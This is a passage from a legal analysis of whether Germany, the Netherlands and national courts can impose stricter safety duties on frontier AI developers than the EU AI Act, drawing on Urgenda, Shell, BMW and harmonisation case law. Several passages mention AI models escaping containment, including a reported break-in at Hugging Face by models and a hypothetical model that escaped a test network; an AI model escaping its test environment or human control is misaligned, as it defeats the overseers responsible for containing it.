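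Germany can probably regulate some of this activity. A duty to contain a model during tests does not stop anyone from selling it later, and it addresses a danger that arises before the EU's market rules apply. Requiring a licence for training, or banning it, would be harder to defend. Most models that companies train are meant for sale, so a ban on training in Germany would prevent German firms from selling models that the Act allows. The Court of Justice could easily see this as the kind of fragmentation the EU legislature wanted to prevent.

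The Commission's broad reading of recital 97 would also leave Germany less room to regulate. If that reading is correct, Chapter V covers the Frankfurt model even though its developer has not released it, and any German rules would add to existing EU duties. A plaintiff therefore has to choose between arguing that the Act protects people from unreleased models and arguing that it leaves this protection to the state.

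Even if Germany has the power, it must respect the company's freedom to establish itself and provide services in the EU. A useful precedent is the Court of Justice's 2003 ruling against Denmark for restricting foods with added vitamins without properly assessing the risk of each. A state may take precautions while the science is uncertain, but it must base them on a real risk assessment, not a purely hypothetical danger. After the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Germany could give concrete reasons for a containment rule. It would be harder to prove that only a complete halt would be enough.

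### Security, work, crime and public purchasing

National security is the largest power that the Act leaves to Member States. The EU Treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each state, and Article 2(3) of the Act preserves that responsibility. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a judgment on the retention of telephone and internet data, the Court of Justice described national security as including protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population. A large cyberattack by an AI model, or with its help, could fit that description.

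Germany has already restricted foreign technology on such grounds. In 2024 the government agreed with telephone companies that they would remove critical Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. By analogy, it could keep a particular AI model out of electricity grids or government networks. But in the same judgment of 2020, the court held that invoking national security does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. If a government required a licence for every frontier model in the name of security, judges would probably still treat the requirement as a market rule.

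Residents who sue may also be unable to make the state use its power to act on security grounds. Governments usually have wide discretion in security matters, and courts rarely tell them which foreign technologies to exclude.

Article 2(11) allows Member States to keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI systems, and to encourage collective agreements to that effect. The Netherlands could, for example, forbid employers to dismiss anyone on the basis of an AI system's score. In Germany, works councils already have a say over technical equipment that can monitor staff. But Article 2(11) concerns workers' rights in relation to their employer, so it would be a weak legal basis for protecting the whole population from a model developed elsewhere.

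Kaminski and Selbst also include crime prevention among the powers Member States retain. A state can punish someone who uses a model to make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. When the European Union banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, the recitals likewise left room for prosecution under other laws and for victims' national remedies, provided that nobody receives two criminal punishments for the same act.

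However, a Member State cannot avoid harmonisation by making it a crime to break a national product rule. In *Ratti* (1979), Italy prosecuted the head of a company that had labelled its solvents according to an EU directive rather than Italian law. The Court of Justice held that, once the deadline for implementing the directive had passed, Italy could not apply its criminal law to someone who had complied with it. Similarly, Germany probably could not punish a developer merely for releasing a model without a German licence, though it could punish one whose recklessness killed people.

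A Member State can also set requirements as a customer. A ministry that buys an AI service can ask bidders to show that independent experts have tested the underlying model. A company that refuses loses the contract but may still sell to everyone else. Public buyers have less freedom when a product carries a CE mark. In *Medipac*, a Greek hospital rejected surgical sutures as unsafe although they carried the CE mark that its tender required. The Court of Justice decided in 2007 that the hospital could not do this without using the safeguard procedure in EU law. General-purpose models carry no CE mark, so public buyers have more freedom with them, as long as they state their requirements in advance and treat bidders equally.

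National authorities have so far intervened most forcefully under data protection law. The Act does not displace the General Data Protection Regulation, which these authorities enforce. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, both times over how the companies handled personal data. An authority cannot use the same power against a model merely because it might help someone build a biological weapon.

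### Asking the Commission to act

A Member State that cannot itself discipline a developer can still turn to the Commission. Under Article 88(2), a national market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority carry out its own tasks under the Act. The advantage for a plaintiff is that such a request requires no new statute and does not put the state in competition with the Commission.

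The condition about the authority's own tasks restricts which requests it can make. If a Dutch regulator is examining a recruitment tool and needs information about the model inside it, the connection to its tasks is clear. The connection is much less clear if the regulator is worried about a model's ability to escape human control. The Act also requires national authorities to work independently, so a minister or a court ruling against the state might not be able to make them submit a request. The government could write to the Commission without relying on Article 88(2), but the letter would have only political weight.

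The Commission does not have to do what the authority asks. The four-month deadline for a reply covers only requests about AI systems, and Article 88(2) sets none for models. A Member State could sue the Commission before the EU courts for failing to act under Article 265 TFEU. It would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act, but the provisions on evaluating and restricting models mostly provide that the Commission "may" use its powers.

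Residents can start the process with a complaint. The 2021 draft gave people affected by AI no right to complain, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that enforcement would lack pressure from them. The adopted Act lets them complain under Article 85, but does not entitle them to a decision against the company. Kaminski and Selbst therefore find no individual right of redress in the Act, although they accept that national courts might apply some of its provisions directly.

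A resident who sends the authority a well-documented complaint can still use it later as evidence that the state knew of the danger. If the authority could have passed the complaint to the Commission but did nothing, the state would find it harder to argue that EU law had left it powerless.

### Permission to depart from the Act

Article 114 TFEU allows a Member State to depart from harmonised rules if the Commission agrees. The conditions depend on whether the state wants to keep an existing rule or introduce a new one.

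Paragraph 4 lets a state ask to keep existing rules for reasons such as public security, human life and health, the environment or the working environment. Germany used this paragraph in the toy safety case and lost. Denmark did better in a 2003 case about food additives, in which the Court of Justice ruled that a state may rely on its own, more cautious assessment of a risk and does not need new scientific evidence or a problem specific to its territory. That ruling would help a state worried about AI, because experts disagree about the size of the danger. But neither Germany nor the Netherlands had a safety statute for general-purpose models when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, so they have no such statute to keep.

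New rules fall under paragraph 5, and the state must meet all of its conditions:

- it has new scientific evidence;
- the evidence relates to the protection of the environment or the working environment;
- the problem is specific to that state;
- the problem arose after the EU adopted the harmonised rules.

Paragraph 6 gives the Commission six months to decide. It checks whether the proposed rule discriminates arbitrarily, is a disguised restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. If it does not reply in time, the state may treat the rule as approved. The Commission can extend the period by up to six months in a complex case, but only if there is no danger to human health.

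Upper Austria tried this route in 2003, when it sought to ban genetically modified crops and animals for three years to protect its organic farms and natural biodiversity. The EU's food safety authority found no new scientific evidence in the material. The Commission refused to allow the ban, adding that small farms like those in Upper Austria existed in every Member State. The province and the Austrian government lost before the EU's lower court in 2005 and before the Court of Justice in 2007.

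The Netherlands had more success with diesel cars. In 2005 it asked to limit their soot emissions to 5 milligrams per kilometre, when EU law allowed 25. It argued that its dense population and heavy traffic made air pollution especially serious. The Commission saw no problem specific to the Netherlands, and the lower court agreed. In *Netherlands v Commission* in 2008, the Court of Justice overturned that result because the Commission had not examined the latest Dutch data carefully enough. The court did not decide that Dutch air was a special case. By then the EU had adopted the 5-milligram limit for new cars in all Member States, starting in 2009.

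A worldwide danger from AI may still pose a problem specific to one state. The requesting state's situation must stand out, but the case law does not require the problem to exist in only one country, so it does not matter that the same model is available in Paris and Amsterdam. For example, about a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level and depends on pumps and barriers that computers help to control. If new research showed that AI models could disable such equipment, the Dutch government could plausibly claim a specific problem, and flooding is at least partly an environmental matter.

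That argument would support a rule about water management, such as a ban on connecting certain AI systems to flood barriers, but not a safety licence for every frontier model sold in the Netherlands. The more general the feared disaster, the harder it is to call it a specifically Dutch problem. A loss of control over AI that threatened all of humanity, for example, would threaten the Netherlands no more than Belgium.

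The restriction to the environment and the working environment is an even greater obstacle because paragraph 5, unlike paragraph 4, does not mention human life, health or public security, the main concerns in an AI case. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that paragraph 8, on public health, might help a Member State obtain permission. But paragraph 8 only lets a state bring a specific public health problem to the Commission's attention, and the Commission must then immediately examine whether to propose measures. It does not authorise the state to act alone in the meantime.

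Under Article 82 of the AI Act, a national authority can require measures against a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The article does not cover general-purpose models. The European Union postponed the high-risk classification through the Omnibus, so it will apply only from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Upper Austria failed to obtain permission to ban genetically modified crops, but in 2015 the EU legislature amended its rules to let Member States ban their cultivation for reasons that include land use and agricultural policy. A similar amendment to the AI Act could let states set stricter rules for dangerous models. The Dutch or German government can argue for such an amendment in Brussels but cannot adopt it alone.

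### How Italy, Germany and the Netherlands have used their powers

Italy was the first Member State to pass a broad national AI law, in September 2025. The law requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, requires professionals to tell their clients when they use AI, and reserves court decisions for human judges. It also makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and encourages public buyers to choose suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

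The Italian parliament was far more careful about regulating the companies that make AI. Article 3(5) of the law states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. The Commission had criticised an earlier draft in November 2024, after Italy submitted it under a directive that requires Member States to notify the Commission of draft technical rules. The Court of Justice held in *CIA Security* in 1996 that national courts may not enforce technical rules that the state failed to notify. The Netherlands and Germany would probably have to notify the Commission of a draft AI safety law too.

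Germany has planned much less. Its draft implementing law was still in the legislative process at the end of May 2026. According to *The AI Act in Germany*, by Monsees and Fuß, the draft mainly sets out who will supervise AI and which fines apply. The Federal Network Agency would be the central authority and receive complaints, while the financial regulator would remain responsible for its own field. An independent chamber within the agency would supervise sensitive systems, for example in policing and border control. The main constitutional dispute was whether a federal body could supervise the authorities of the German states, the *Länder*. The draft contains nothing comparable on whether Germany should set its own safety rules for models.

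The Dutch bill of April 2026 has a similar purpose. Organising supervision is substantial work: artificialintelligenceact.eu's list of Member States' responsibilities, *The AI Act*, has 55 categories of activity for national enforcement alone. But these activities put EU rules into practice, and neither the German nor the Dutch bill adds a safety standard for frontier models.

The three governments thus act as if they have little power over the companies that build general-purpose models. Their behaviour is only modest evidence of what EU law allows. A government may avoid national rules because it fears a dispute with the Commission, wants to attract AI companies or considers the EU rules sufficient. In court, a plaintiff could point out that neither Germany nor the Netherlands is known to have asked the Commission for a derogation under Article 114 or to have used Article 88(2) to request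 action against a frontier developer.

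## Can a national court demand more than EU rules require?

Defendants accused of doing too little about a danger often answer that they already comply with EU law. Dutch judges rejected that answer in two climate cases, and Germany's highest civil court accepted it in March 2026. The difference comes partly from EU law and partly from how each country's courts determine the duty of care. A plaintiff in an AI case would therefore need the AI Act to leave room for a stricter duty and a national court to be willing to recognise one.

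### Why the EU target did not excuse the Dutch state

In Urgenda, the Dutch state argued that it was meeting its European obligations. The EU pursued its joint target of 20 per cent in two ways. Power stations and heavy industry took part in emissions trading, in which companies need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and the EU limits the number of allowances. For most other emissions, such as those from traffic, buildings and farming, each Member State had its own target. The Dutch target was 16 per cent below the 2005 level.

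Complying with these rules did not decide the case, because they covered only the Netherlands' obligations to the EU, and the case concerned its obligations to its residents under the human rights convention. The state also could not use the joint target as evidence of what was safe, because the target was below the international range of 25 to 40 per cent and the EU had offered to cut 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts.

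The state's argument about emissions trading was harder to answer. If the Netherlands closed a coal-fired power station, the owner would no longer need its allowances, a factory in Poland could buy them, and total European emissions would stay the same. In 2018 the Hague Court of Appeal rejected this "waterbed" argument because it saw no reason to assume that other countries would do less than the Netherlands. The state also feared companies would move to countries with weaker rules. The legal scholar Phillip Paiement recalls in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Bundle of Duties* (2024) that the court found this fear speculative and held that a state that cannot solve a global problem alone must still do what it can on its own territory.

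EU law allowed the Netherlands to do more than EU rules required; otherwise, Urgenda would have lost. The EU's emissions trading system is based on Article 192 TFEU, the treaty article on environmental policy. Article 193 allows Member States to adopt stricter protective measures than those the EU adopts under Article 192, provided they respect the rest of the treaties. The Dutch parliament did this during the litigation by banning coal from electricity generation. The Hemweg power station in Amsterdam had to stop burning coal at the end of 2019, although the emissions trading rules permitted it to continue.

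Dutch courts still require more of the state than a promise to follow EU rules. On 24 November 2026, the Hague Court of Appeal told the government to continue with binding national climate targets in line with the Paris Agreement, as Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026) reports. The EU already had its own climate law with binding targets by then.

### Milieudefensie v Shell

The environmental organisation Milieudefensie sued the oil company Shell rather than the state. In 2021 the District Court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the emissions of the whole group by 45 per cent by 2030, compared with 2019. The order included "scope 3" emissions, which make up about 95 per cent of Shell's total. Other companies and consumers cause these emissions, mostly by burning the oil and gas that Shell sells them. The court accepted that Shell owed nothing extra for emissions already subject to EU emissions trading,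 but these were only a small part of the total.

On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order, but it rejected Shell's argument that EU law had already settled what companies must do about their emissions. EU law included emissions trading and rules on sustainability reporting and supply-chain due diligence. However, the court said in paragraph 7.53 that neither the European nor the Dutch legislature had declared that a company complying with these laws need do nothing further. Governments had stressed that companies have their own duty of care. The existing rules therefore left room for a stricter duty under Dutch private law.

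The claim failed because Milieudefensie had asked for a percentage. Shell had already committed itself to halving the emissions from its own operations by 2030, compared with 2016, so the court saw no threatened breach there. For scope 3, 45 per cent was the reduction the world as a whole had to achieve, and the judges found no scientific consensus on a figure for oil and gas. They also noted that Shell's emissions could rise while the world's fell, for example if a power station replaced coal with gas from Shell.

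The court also doubted that the order would work. About two-thirds of Shell's scope 3 emissions come from products that it buys from other producers and resells, and competitors could take over this trade if Shell gave it up. Paiement objects that the same court had rejected this kind of argument from the Dutch state in Urgenda. The cases differ, since a trading business moves more easily than a country's industry, but he points out that the court did not explain in its 2024 judgment why the differences should lead to opposite results.

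An AI developer would certainly argue that if a court stopped it from releasing a powerful model, a competitor might release a similar one a few months later. This substitution argument is less convincing against an order to make a particular model safer, because such an order reduces the danger from that model whatever competitors do.

On 25 June 2026 a Paris court also ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of the oil and gas it sells, according to Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* The claimants relied on a 2017 French statute that requires large companies to identify and prevent serious harm. The Netherlands has no such statute, so Milieudefensie relies on the open-ended duty of care in Dutch law.

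Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the parties on 22 May 2026. According to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026), the organisation still wants a binding target, which Shell calls ineffective and counterproductive. The court examines whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons, as Shell explains in its account of the hearing. It does not retry the facts.

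The parties filed their last written replies in July. The Advocate General, an independent lawyer attached to the court, will next give an advisory opinion. Milieudefensie's *Shell's contradictions and our response* expects it by the end of 2026. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says it could be delayed until early 2027 and expects the judgment in the second or third quarter of that year. Neither the opinion nor the judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Until the judgment comes, paragraph 7.53 is the most useful Dutch authority for a plaintiff who wants more than EU rules require, but it is not settled law.

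### BMW and Mercedes

In Germany, three directors of the environmental organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued BMW and Mercedes-Benz as private individuals. They wanted BMW to stop selling combustion-engine cars anywhere in the world after 31 October 2030, unless it ensured that the cars added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. They also wanted BMW to stop selling new ones before that date if the cars it had sold since the start of 2022 had emitted more than 604 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in use.

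The claimants tried to apply the reasoning of Neubauer to private law. They argued that if BMW used too much of Germany's remaining emissions budget, the legislature would later have to restrict almost every part of daily life, and that these restrictions would violate their right of personality, which German private law protects. They did not argue that BMW's emissions would injure them directly.

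The Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, BGH) dismissed both claims on 23 March 2026. In the BMW case, it held that German law recognises a rough emissions budget for the country but does not divide it among companies, so BMW had no budget of its own to exceed (BGH, *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor*, 2026). The court added that only the legislature would be responsible for drastic climate laws in the future.

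The claimants could still have won if BMW had breached its duty of care. Under German law, anyone who creates a danger must take the precautions that a sensible and reasonably cautious person would think necessary. The BGH agrees with the Hague Court of Appeal that obeying public law does not automatically satisfy a duty of care. But the BGH recognises an exception, which German lawyers call a blocking effect (*Sperrwirkung*). If two conditions are met, a civil court will not normally demand more than a public-law rule does.

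- The rule exists precisely to prevent the danger that the claimant complains of.
- The circumstances of the individual case play no decisive part.

The judges found such a rule in Regulation 2019/631, which limits the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in the EU. It refers expressly to the Paris Agreement and lowers the limits in stages until a general ban on new combustion cars takes effect in 2035. BMW complied with it. The regulation could block the claim because it dealt with the activity that the claimants wanted to stop. General rules on factory permits or technical vehicle approval would not have been enough. An order to end sales in 2030 would have undermined the EU legislature's decision to allow them until 2035.

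The regulation, however, limits only the average emissions per kilometre of the new cars that a manufacturer registers in the EU in a year, not their total emissions. A manufacturer that doubled its sales at the same average would roughly double the emissions from its new cars and still comply. The regulation also does not cover cars sold in China or the United States, and the claimants wanted a worldwide ban. The BGH's reasoning is therefore strongest against the demand for an earlier end date, at least within the EU. It is weaker against the limit of 604 million tonnes, because the EU had not set any such total.

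In Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026), Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff also call the reasoning about the regulation questionable, although they concede that the regulation may leave private law little room to phase out combustion cars. They think a claim aimed directly at BMW's emissions might have had a different result. A claim of that kind against Volkswagen, supported by Greenpeace, was before an appeal court when they wrote in May. In a Peruvian farmer's case against the energy company RWE, the higher regional court in Hamm accepted in 2025 that a large emitter can in principle be liable for a specific danger to someone's property, even if it has all its permits. The farmer lost because the danger to his house was too small.

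Other parts of the BMW judgment would matter in an AI case. As a fallback, the claimants asked for an order forbidding BMW to do anything incompatible with climate neutrality by 2045 or 2050. The judges found this too vague to enforce, because BMW could not have known what to do. A request that a developer keep the risk from its models "acceptable" would have the same defect. The judges also remarked that looser EU limits for cars would count even more against the claim. A developer could argue the same about any future amendment that lightened the duties in the AI Act.

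The claimants had a month after receiving the judgments to complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, but no such complaint seems to be publicly known. The court is considering other complaints against the amended Federal Climate Change Act, and its decision could change the constitutional reasoning that the claimants borrowed. That decision would not necessarily affect the blocking effect, which is a doctrine of private law.

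### The different treaty basis of the AI Act

Regulation 2019/631 rests on Article 192 TFEU, as do emissions trading and the national climate targets. Article 193 therefore applied in the BMW case, as it did in Urgenda, and EU environmental law did not prevent Germany from being stricter. A sales ban might still have conflicted with the EU rules on vehicle approval, which rest on Article 114 and forbid Member States to keep approved cars off the market. The BGH rejected the claim because, in its view, German private law should not require more than the regulation did. A German court could likewise decline to go beyond the AI Act, even where EU law would let it demand more.

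The Court of Justice has given Member States wide latitude in Article 193 cases. Germany limited the organic content of waste in landfills more strictly than an EU directive did, and a local waste authority challenged the German rules. In 2005 the court held that Germany could keep them because they pursued the same aim as the directive and went further in the same direction. By that logic, a stricter safety test for AI models would be acceptable if the AI Act were an environmental law.

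But the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, and Article 193 does not apply to it. Only a Member State can ask the Commission for permission to depart from the Act, so a judge in The Hague who considers the Act too weak cannot ask the Commission to approve a stricter duty of care.

A law based on Article 114 can itself allow stricter national rules, so the treaty basis alone does not settle the question. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, for example, lets member states give consumers stronger protection. The EU laws on reporting and due diligence that Shell invoked also rest partly on Article 114, and the Hague Court of Appeal still found that a company can have duties beyond them. A plaintiff could argue that the AI Act, too, has no provision making a provider's compliance with it sufficient.

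The text of the AI Act weakens that argument. In the Shell case, the court looked for a sign that the legislature wanted to exclude further duties. Article 1(2) of the AI Act provides such a sign, as does recital 1 for AI systems, and the few provisions that expressly allow stricter national rules concern other matters. A Dutch court could follow paragraph 7.53 of the Shell judgment and still conclude that the AI Act is more exhaustive than the climate laws.

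The answer would depend heavily on what the plaintiff wanted the court to do, as two judgments on the Construction Products Directive show. That directive also rested on what is now Article 114. In one of them, the Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Germany had broken EU law because its building rules required extra national approvals for products, such as pipe seals and gates, that already carried the European CE mark. The directive guaranteed these products access to the market.

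Two years later the court decided *James Elliott Construction*. A builder in Dublin had used crushed rock that contained pyrite, and the rock swelled and cracked the floors of a new building. The builder sued the supplier under Irish sales law. The court held that the directive's presumption of fitness for use did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality. The directive regulated how products reached the market, not a buyer's claim for compensation over a bad delivery.

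### Compensation after harm

The AI Act similarly leaves room for claims under other laws. Recital 9 preserves people's rights and remedies under other EU law, including compensation for defective products. Articles 57 and 60 keep companies liable under EU and national law for damage they cause while testing AI systems, whether in a supervised environment or in real-world conditions. Article 85 gives people a right to complain "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies".

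None of these clauses authorises a national judge to create a new condition for releasing a model. Article 85 preserves remedies but does not set the standard a court should apply, and Articles 57 and 60 concern liability for damage. The clauses do show that the EU legislature expected civil courts to deal with harm from AI and did not regard the Commission's supervision as a substitute for liability.

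The most important liability law is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault, and the directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer whose model is part of another company's product can be liable as the maker of a component.

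A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. An injured person can get compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult with complex software, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

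Suppose a model sold after that date helps an intruder disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family could ask for the developer's safety tests and argue that the model lacked the protection the public could expect. Compliance with the AI Act would be evidence in the developer's favour but would not automatically defeat the claim. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

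The directive does not help people who want to stop the model before it hurts anyone. It provides compensation to individuals who have suffered damage, and fear of a future catastrophe does not count as damage. It also fully harmonises the rules on liability for defective products, so Dutch and German law may not set stricter ones. The Court of Justice read the old directive the same way in *González Sánchez* in 2002. A Spanish patient who said that a blood transfusion had infected her with hepatitis C could not rely on an older Spanish law that made product liability claims easier. Claims on other grounds, such as the defendant's fault, remained possible, and the new directive also preserves them.

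The EU had planned to regulate some of those fault-based claims as well. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in certain cases, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. Member States could have kept rules more favourable to victims. Seeing no prospect of agreement, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

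A plaintiff can cite the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive to argue that fault remains a matter for national law. This argument is convincing for claims brought after harm has occurred, but it offers little support for court orders made in advance to prevent harm. The proposal dealt only with compensation and would have left the definition of fault largely to the Member States, so withdrawing it created no new power to regulate the release of models.

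### An extra test for a provider that follows the code

Suppose an American company is about to release a model with systemic risk in the Netherlands. It has signed the code of practice and reported its own evaluations to the AI Office. The code normally also requires tests by outside experts, but the company uses an exception for models that are similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed. A Dutch foundation disagrees and asks a court to forbid the release until an independent laboratory has spent six weeks trying to make the model break out of a closed computer network. Assume that the court has jurisdiction over the company, which is a separate question.

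The foundation has a reasonable case under Dutch private law. The standard comes from a 1965 judgment about a Coca-Cola deliveryman who left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a customer fell in. The Supreme Court asked how likely people were to be inattentive, how likely an accident then was, how serious the injury could be and how much trouble a precaution would have been. Six weeks of testing is a modest burden for a company that spends billions on a model, and the possible harm is very large. The parties would mainly dispute how likely that harm is. The foundation could cite the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that models do leave their test environments.

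The claim would also apply a lesson from the Shell case by asking for one specific act, which a court can describe and enforce, instead of a percentage. Paiement recommends that climate plaintiffs replace the single reduction target with a bundle of concrete duties, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* notes that they increasingly demand specific preventive conduct. The foundation would still need experts who agree that this test detects the danger. If half of them considered six weeks pointless and the other half wanted a year, the claim could fail for lack of expert agreement, as the demand for a 45 per cent reduction did.

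EU law is the greater obstacle. Article 55 already requires a state-of-the-art evaluation, and the foundation wants a further test as a condition of release in one country, just as Germany demanded one for pipe seals. The foundation could reply that a judgment binds only one company, whereas the German rules applied to every manufacturer. But other foundations could bring the same claim against other developers, and courts in 27 countries could each prescribe a different test. Article 114 exists to prevent that result, so the court would probably have to refuse the order.

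The home-state rule in the e-Commerce Directive might also block the claim if an Irish company provides the service to Dutch users. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the Court of Justice held that the directive covers private-law claims too. The foundation would then have to show that Irish law also requires the test, or that one of the directive's narrow exceptions applies.

The foundation would do better to argue that Article 55 itself requires the test. If outside testing has become the state of the art for such models, a company that skips it may breach the Act even if an exception in the voluntary code allows it to. The judge would then be applying EU law rather than adding to it, so harmonisation would be no objection.

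The company would answer that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Article 55. The foundation could cite *Muñoz*, a 2002 judgment in which a trader complained that a competitor was selling grapes under the wrong variety name, contrary to EU quality rules. The Court of Justice held that one trader must be able to enforce those rules against another in a civil court, even though public inspectors also monitored compliance. But the grape rules did not reserve enforcement to a single authority.

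The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, is a closer comparison. It makes the Commission the sole public enforcer, yet it contains an article on how national courts should cooperate with the Commission. The AI Act has no such article for Chapter V. This could mean that private claims are excluded or that the ordinary rules apply to them, and no court has yet decided. A Dutch judge would have good reason to make a preliminary reference, which puts a question of EU law to the Court of Justice before the national court rules. The BGH refused to make one in the BMW case because it thought the answer obvious, but the answer here is far from obvious.

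In Germany the foundation would also face the blocking effect. Article 55 is meant to prevent systemic risk, so a German court could easily find that it addresses the danger in dispute. The foundation could point out that the regulation on cars contains numbers and dates, while Article 55 only requires the provider to assess and mitigate risks. It is hard to say that a legislature has fixed the required level of care when it has let the company decide most of it.

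The particular facts of a case could help a claimant even more. The BGH stressed that the BMW case had no special circumstances. If the company's own engineers had recorded that the model twice escaped from a test network, and the company planned to release it without repairing the fault, the blocking effect would be much harder to justify under German law. Prescribing a new test for the market would still conflict with the AI Act, but a claim that the company had breached Article 55 would be much stronger.

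## Which fundamental rights apply, and can a national court test the AI Act?

A plaintiff who sues the state over AI risk would rely mainly on the right to life. The Basic Law and the European Convention on Human Rights protect it, and so does Article 2 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has been binding since 2009. The three texts are similar, but which one applies determines which judges have the final say. In Urgenda and Neubauer, national judges decided for themselves what the state owed its residents, but they must follow the Court of Justice if the Charter alone applies.

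### When German courts apply the Charter

The German rule comes from two decisions of 6 November 2019, both about old news stories on the internet. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten I* (2019) concerned a man who had shot two people dead on a yacht in 1981. After his release from prison, searches for his name returned articles about the murders from the online archive of the magazine *Der Spiegel*. EU data protection law let each Member State balance privacy against press freedom in its own way, so the court applied the Basic Law. The man won, and the civil courts had to reconsider his claim.

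In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten II* (2019), a company manager wanted Google to stop showing a link to a television report that accused her of treating an employee unfairly. EU law fully determined what she could demand of a search engine. The court therefore applied only the Charter and rejected her complaint.

Where EU law leaves the Member States a choice, German courts mainly apply the Basic Law and presume that doing so also satisfies the Charter. Where EU law decides the matter fully, the Charter replaces the Basic Law, because 27 national standards would defeat the purpose of a uniform rule. To tell which situation applies, judges must examine the specific provision rather than the whole field of law. The Federal Constitutional Court assumes full harmonisation when a regulation settles a matter definitively, even if it allows narrow exceptions. Vague wording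 may only help authorities apply one European standard to different facts, without leaving the Member States a choice.

Article 55 of the AI Act seems vague in this second way. Providers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but nothing in the article suggests that Germany and Portugal may set different standards for acceptable risk. A German court would therefore probably apply the Charter in cases about models on the EU market.

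This would weaken a complaint modelled on Neubauer. The Federal Constitutional Court let the climate complainants rely on the Basic Law because the Federal Climate Change Act was "not fully determined by EU law", although parts of it may have implemented EU obligations. The more completely the AI Act governs models, the less the Basic Law can require of the German legislature. The Basic Law could hardly require the Bundestag to introduce a safety test for models on sale. It could still apply to a complaint that Germany had no plan for a large cyberattack carried out by AI, because the AI Act does not regulate civil protection. It could also apply to a model that an American company uses only for research in Frankfurt, if the AI Act does not cover that model.

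Since 2019 a German resident can rely on the Charter in a constitutional complaint. Constitutional courts in Austria, Belgium and Italy had applied the Charter earlier, and *Friendly takeover or the power of the first word* describes the German judges as comparatively late to change course. But the German court reviews how German authorities and courts apply EU law, and only the Commission enforces the Act's duties for model providers, so there would often be no German decision to complain about. One possible exception is a market surveillance authority's refusal to pass on a well-documented complaint about a model.

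The choice between the Basic Law and the Charter also affects which rights defendants can invoke. Under the Basic Law, a foreign company can invoke fundamental rights only if it is based in the EU. The Charter's freedom to conduct a business has no such limit, so the judges took Google's freedom into account even though the defendant was an American company. OpenAI's parent company could invoke it too.

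### How much stricter national rights may be

National judges may want to give residents more protection than the Charter does. The Court of Justice set the limit on this in two judgments of 26 February 2013.

In *Melloni*, Italy had asked Spain to surrender a man whom an Italian court had convicted of bankruptcy fraud in his absence, though his own lawyers had defended him. Spain's constitutional court had until then required the possibility of a retrial in such cases. The Court of Justice held that Spain could not add this condition, because the EU law on arrest warrants listed exhaustively when a country could make surrender conditional on a retrial, and this case was not on the list. Article 53 of the Charter preserves rights in national constitutions, but it does not allow a Member State to use them against a uniform EU rule.

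*Åkerberg Fransson* concerned a Swedish fisherman who had paid tax penalties and was then prosecuted over the same false declarations. Part of the case was about value added tax. EU law requires Member States to collect this tax effectively but lets them choose the penalties. Because of that choice, Swedish courts could apply their own standard of fundamental rights protection, provided it did not fall below the Charter's or compromise the primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law.

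Like the Spanish retrial, a compulsory German or Dutch safety test for models on the market would add a condition to a matter the EU has settled. Basing the test on the right to life would not make it permissible. Under *Åkerberg Fransson*, however, a court could insist on a stricter national standard for the parts of the Act that Member States carry out themselves, such as setting penalties for companies under national supervision.

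### The Convention in Dutch courts

Article 120 of the Dutch Constitution forbids judges to review Acts of Parliament against the Constitution, but Article 94 requires them not to apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. In practice, the European Convention on Human Rights therefore provides much of the protection in the Netherlands that the Basic Law provides in Germany. De Sadeleer (2021), in *Climate Change Litigation in the EU*, emphasises that the Dutch courts in Urgenda gave Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention direct effect, even though the state could choose its own measures. He adds that the Convention sets only a minimum, so national courts may protect people further.

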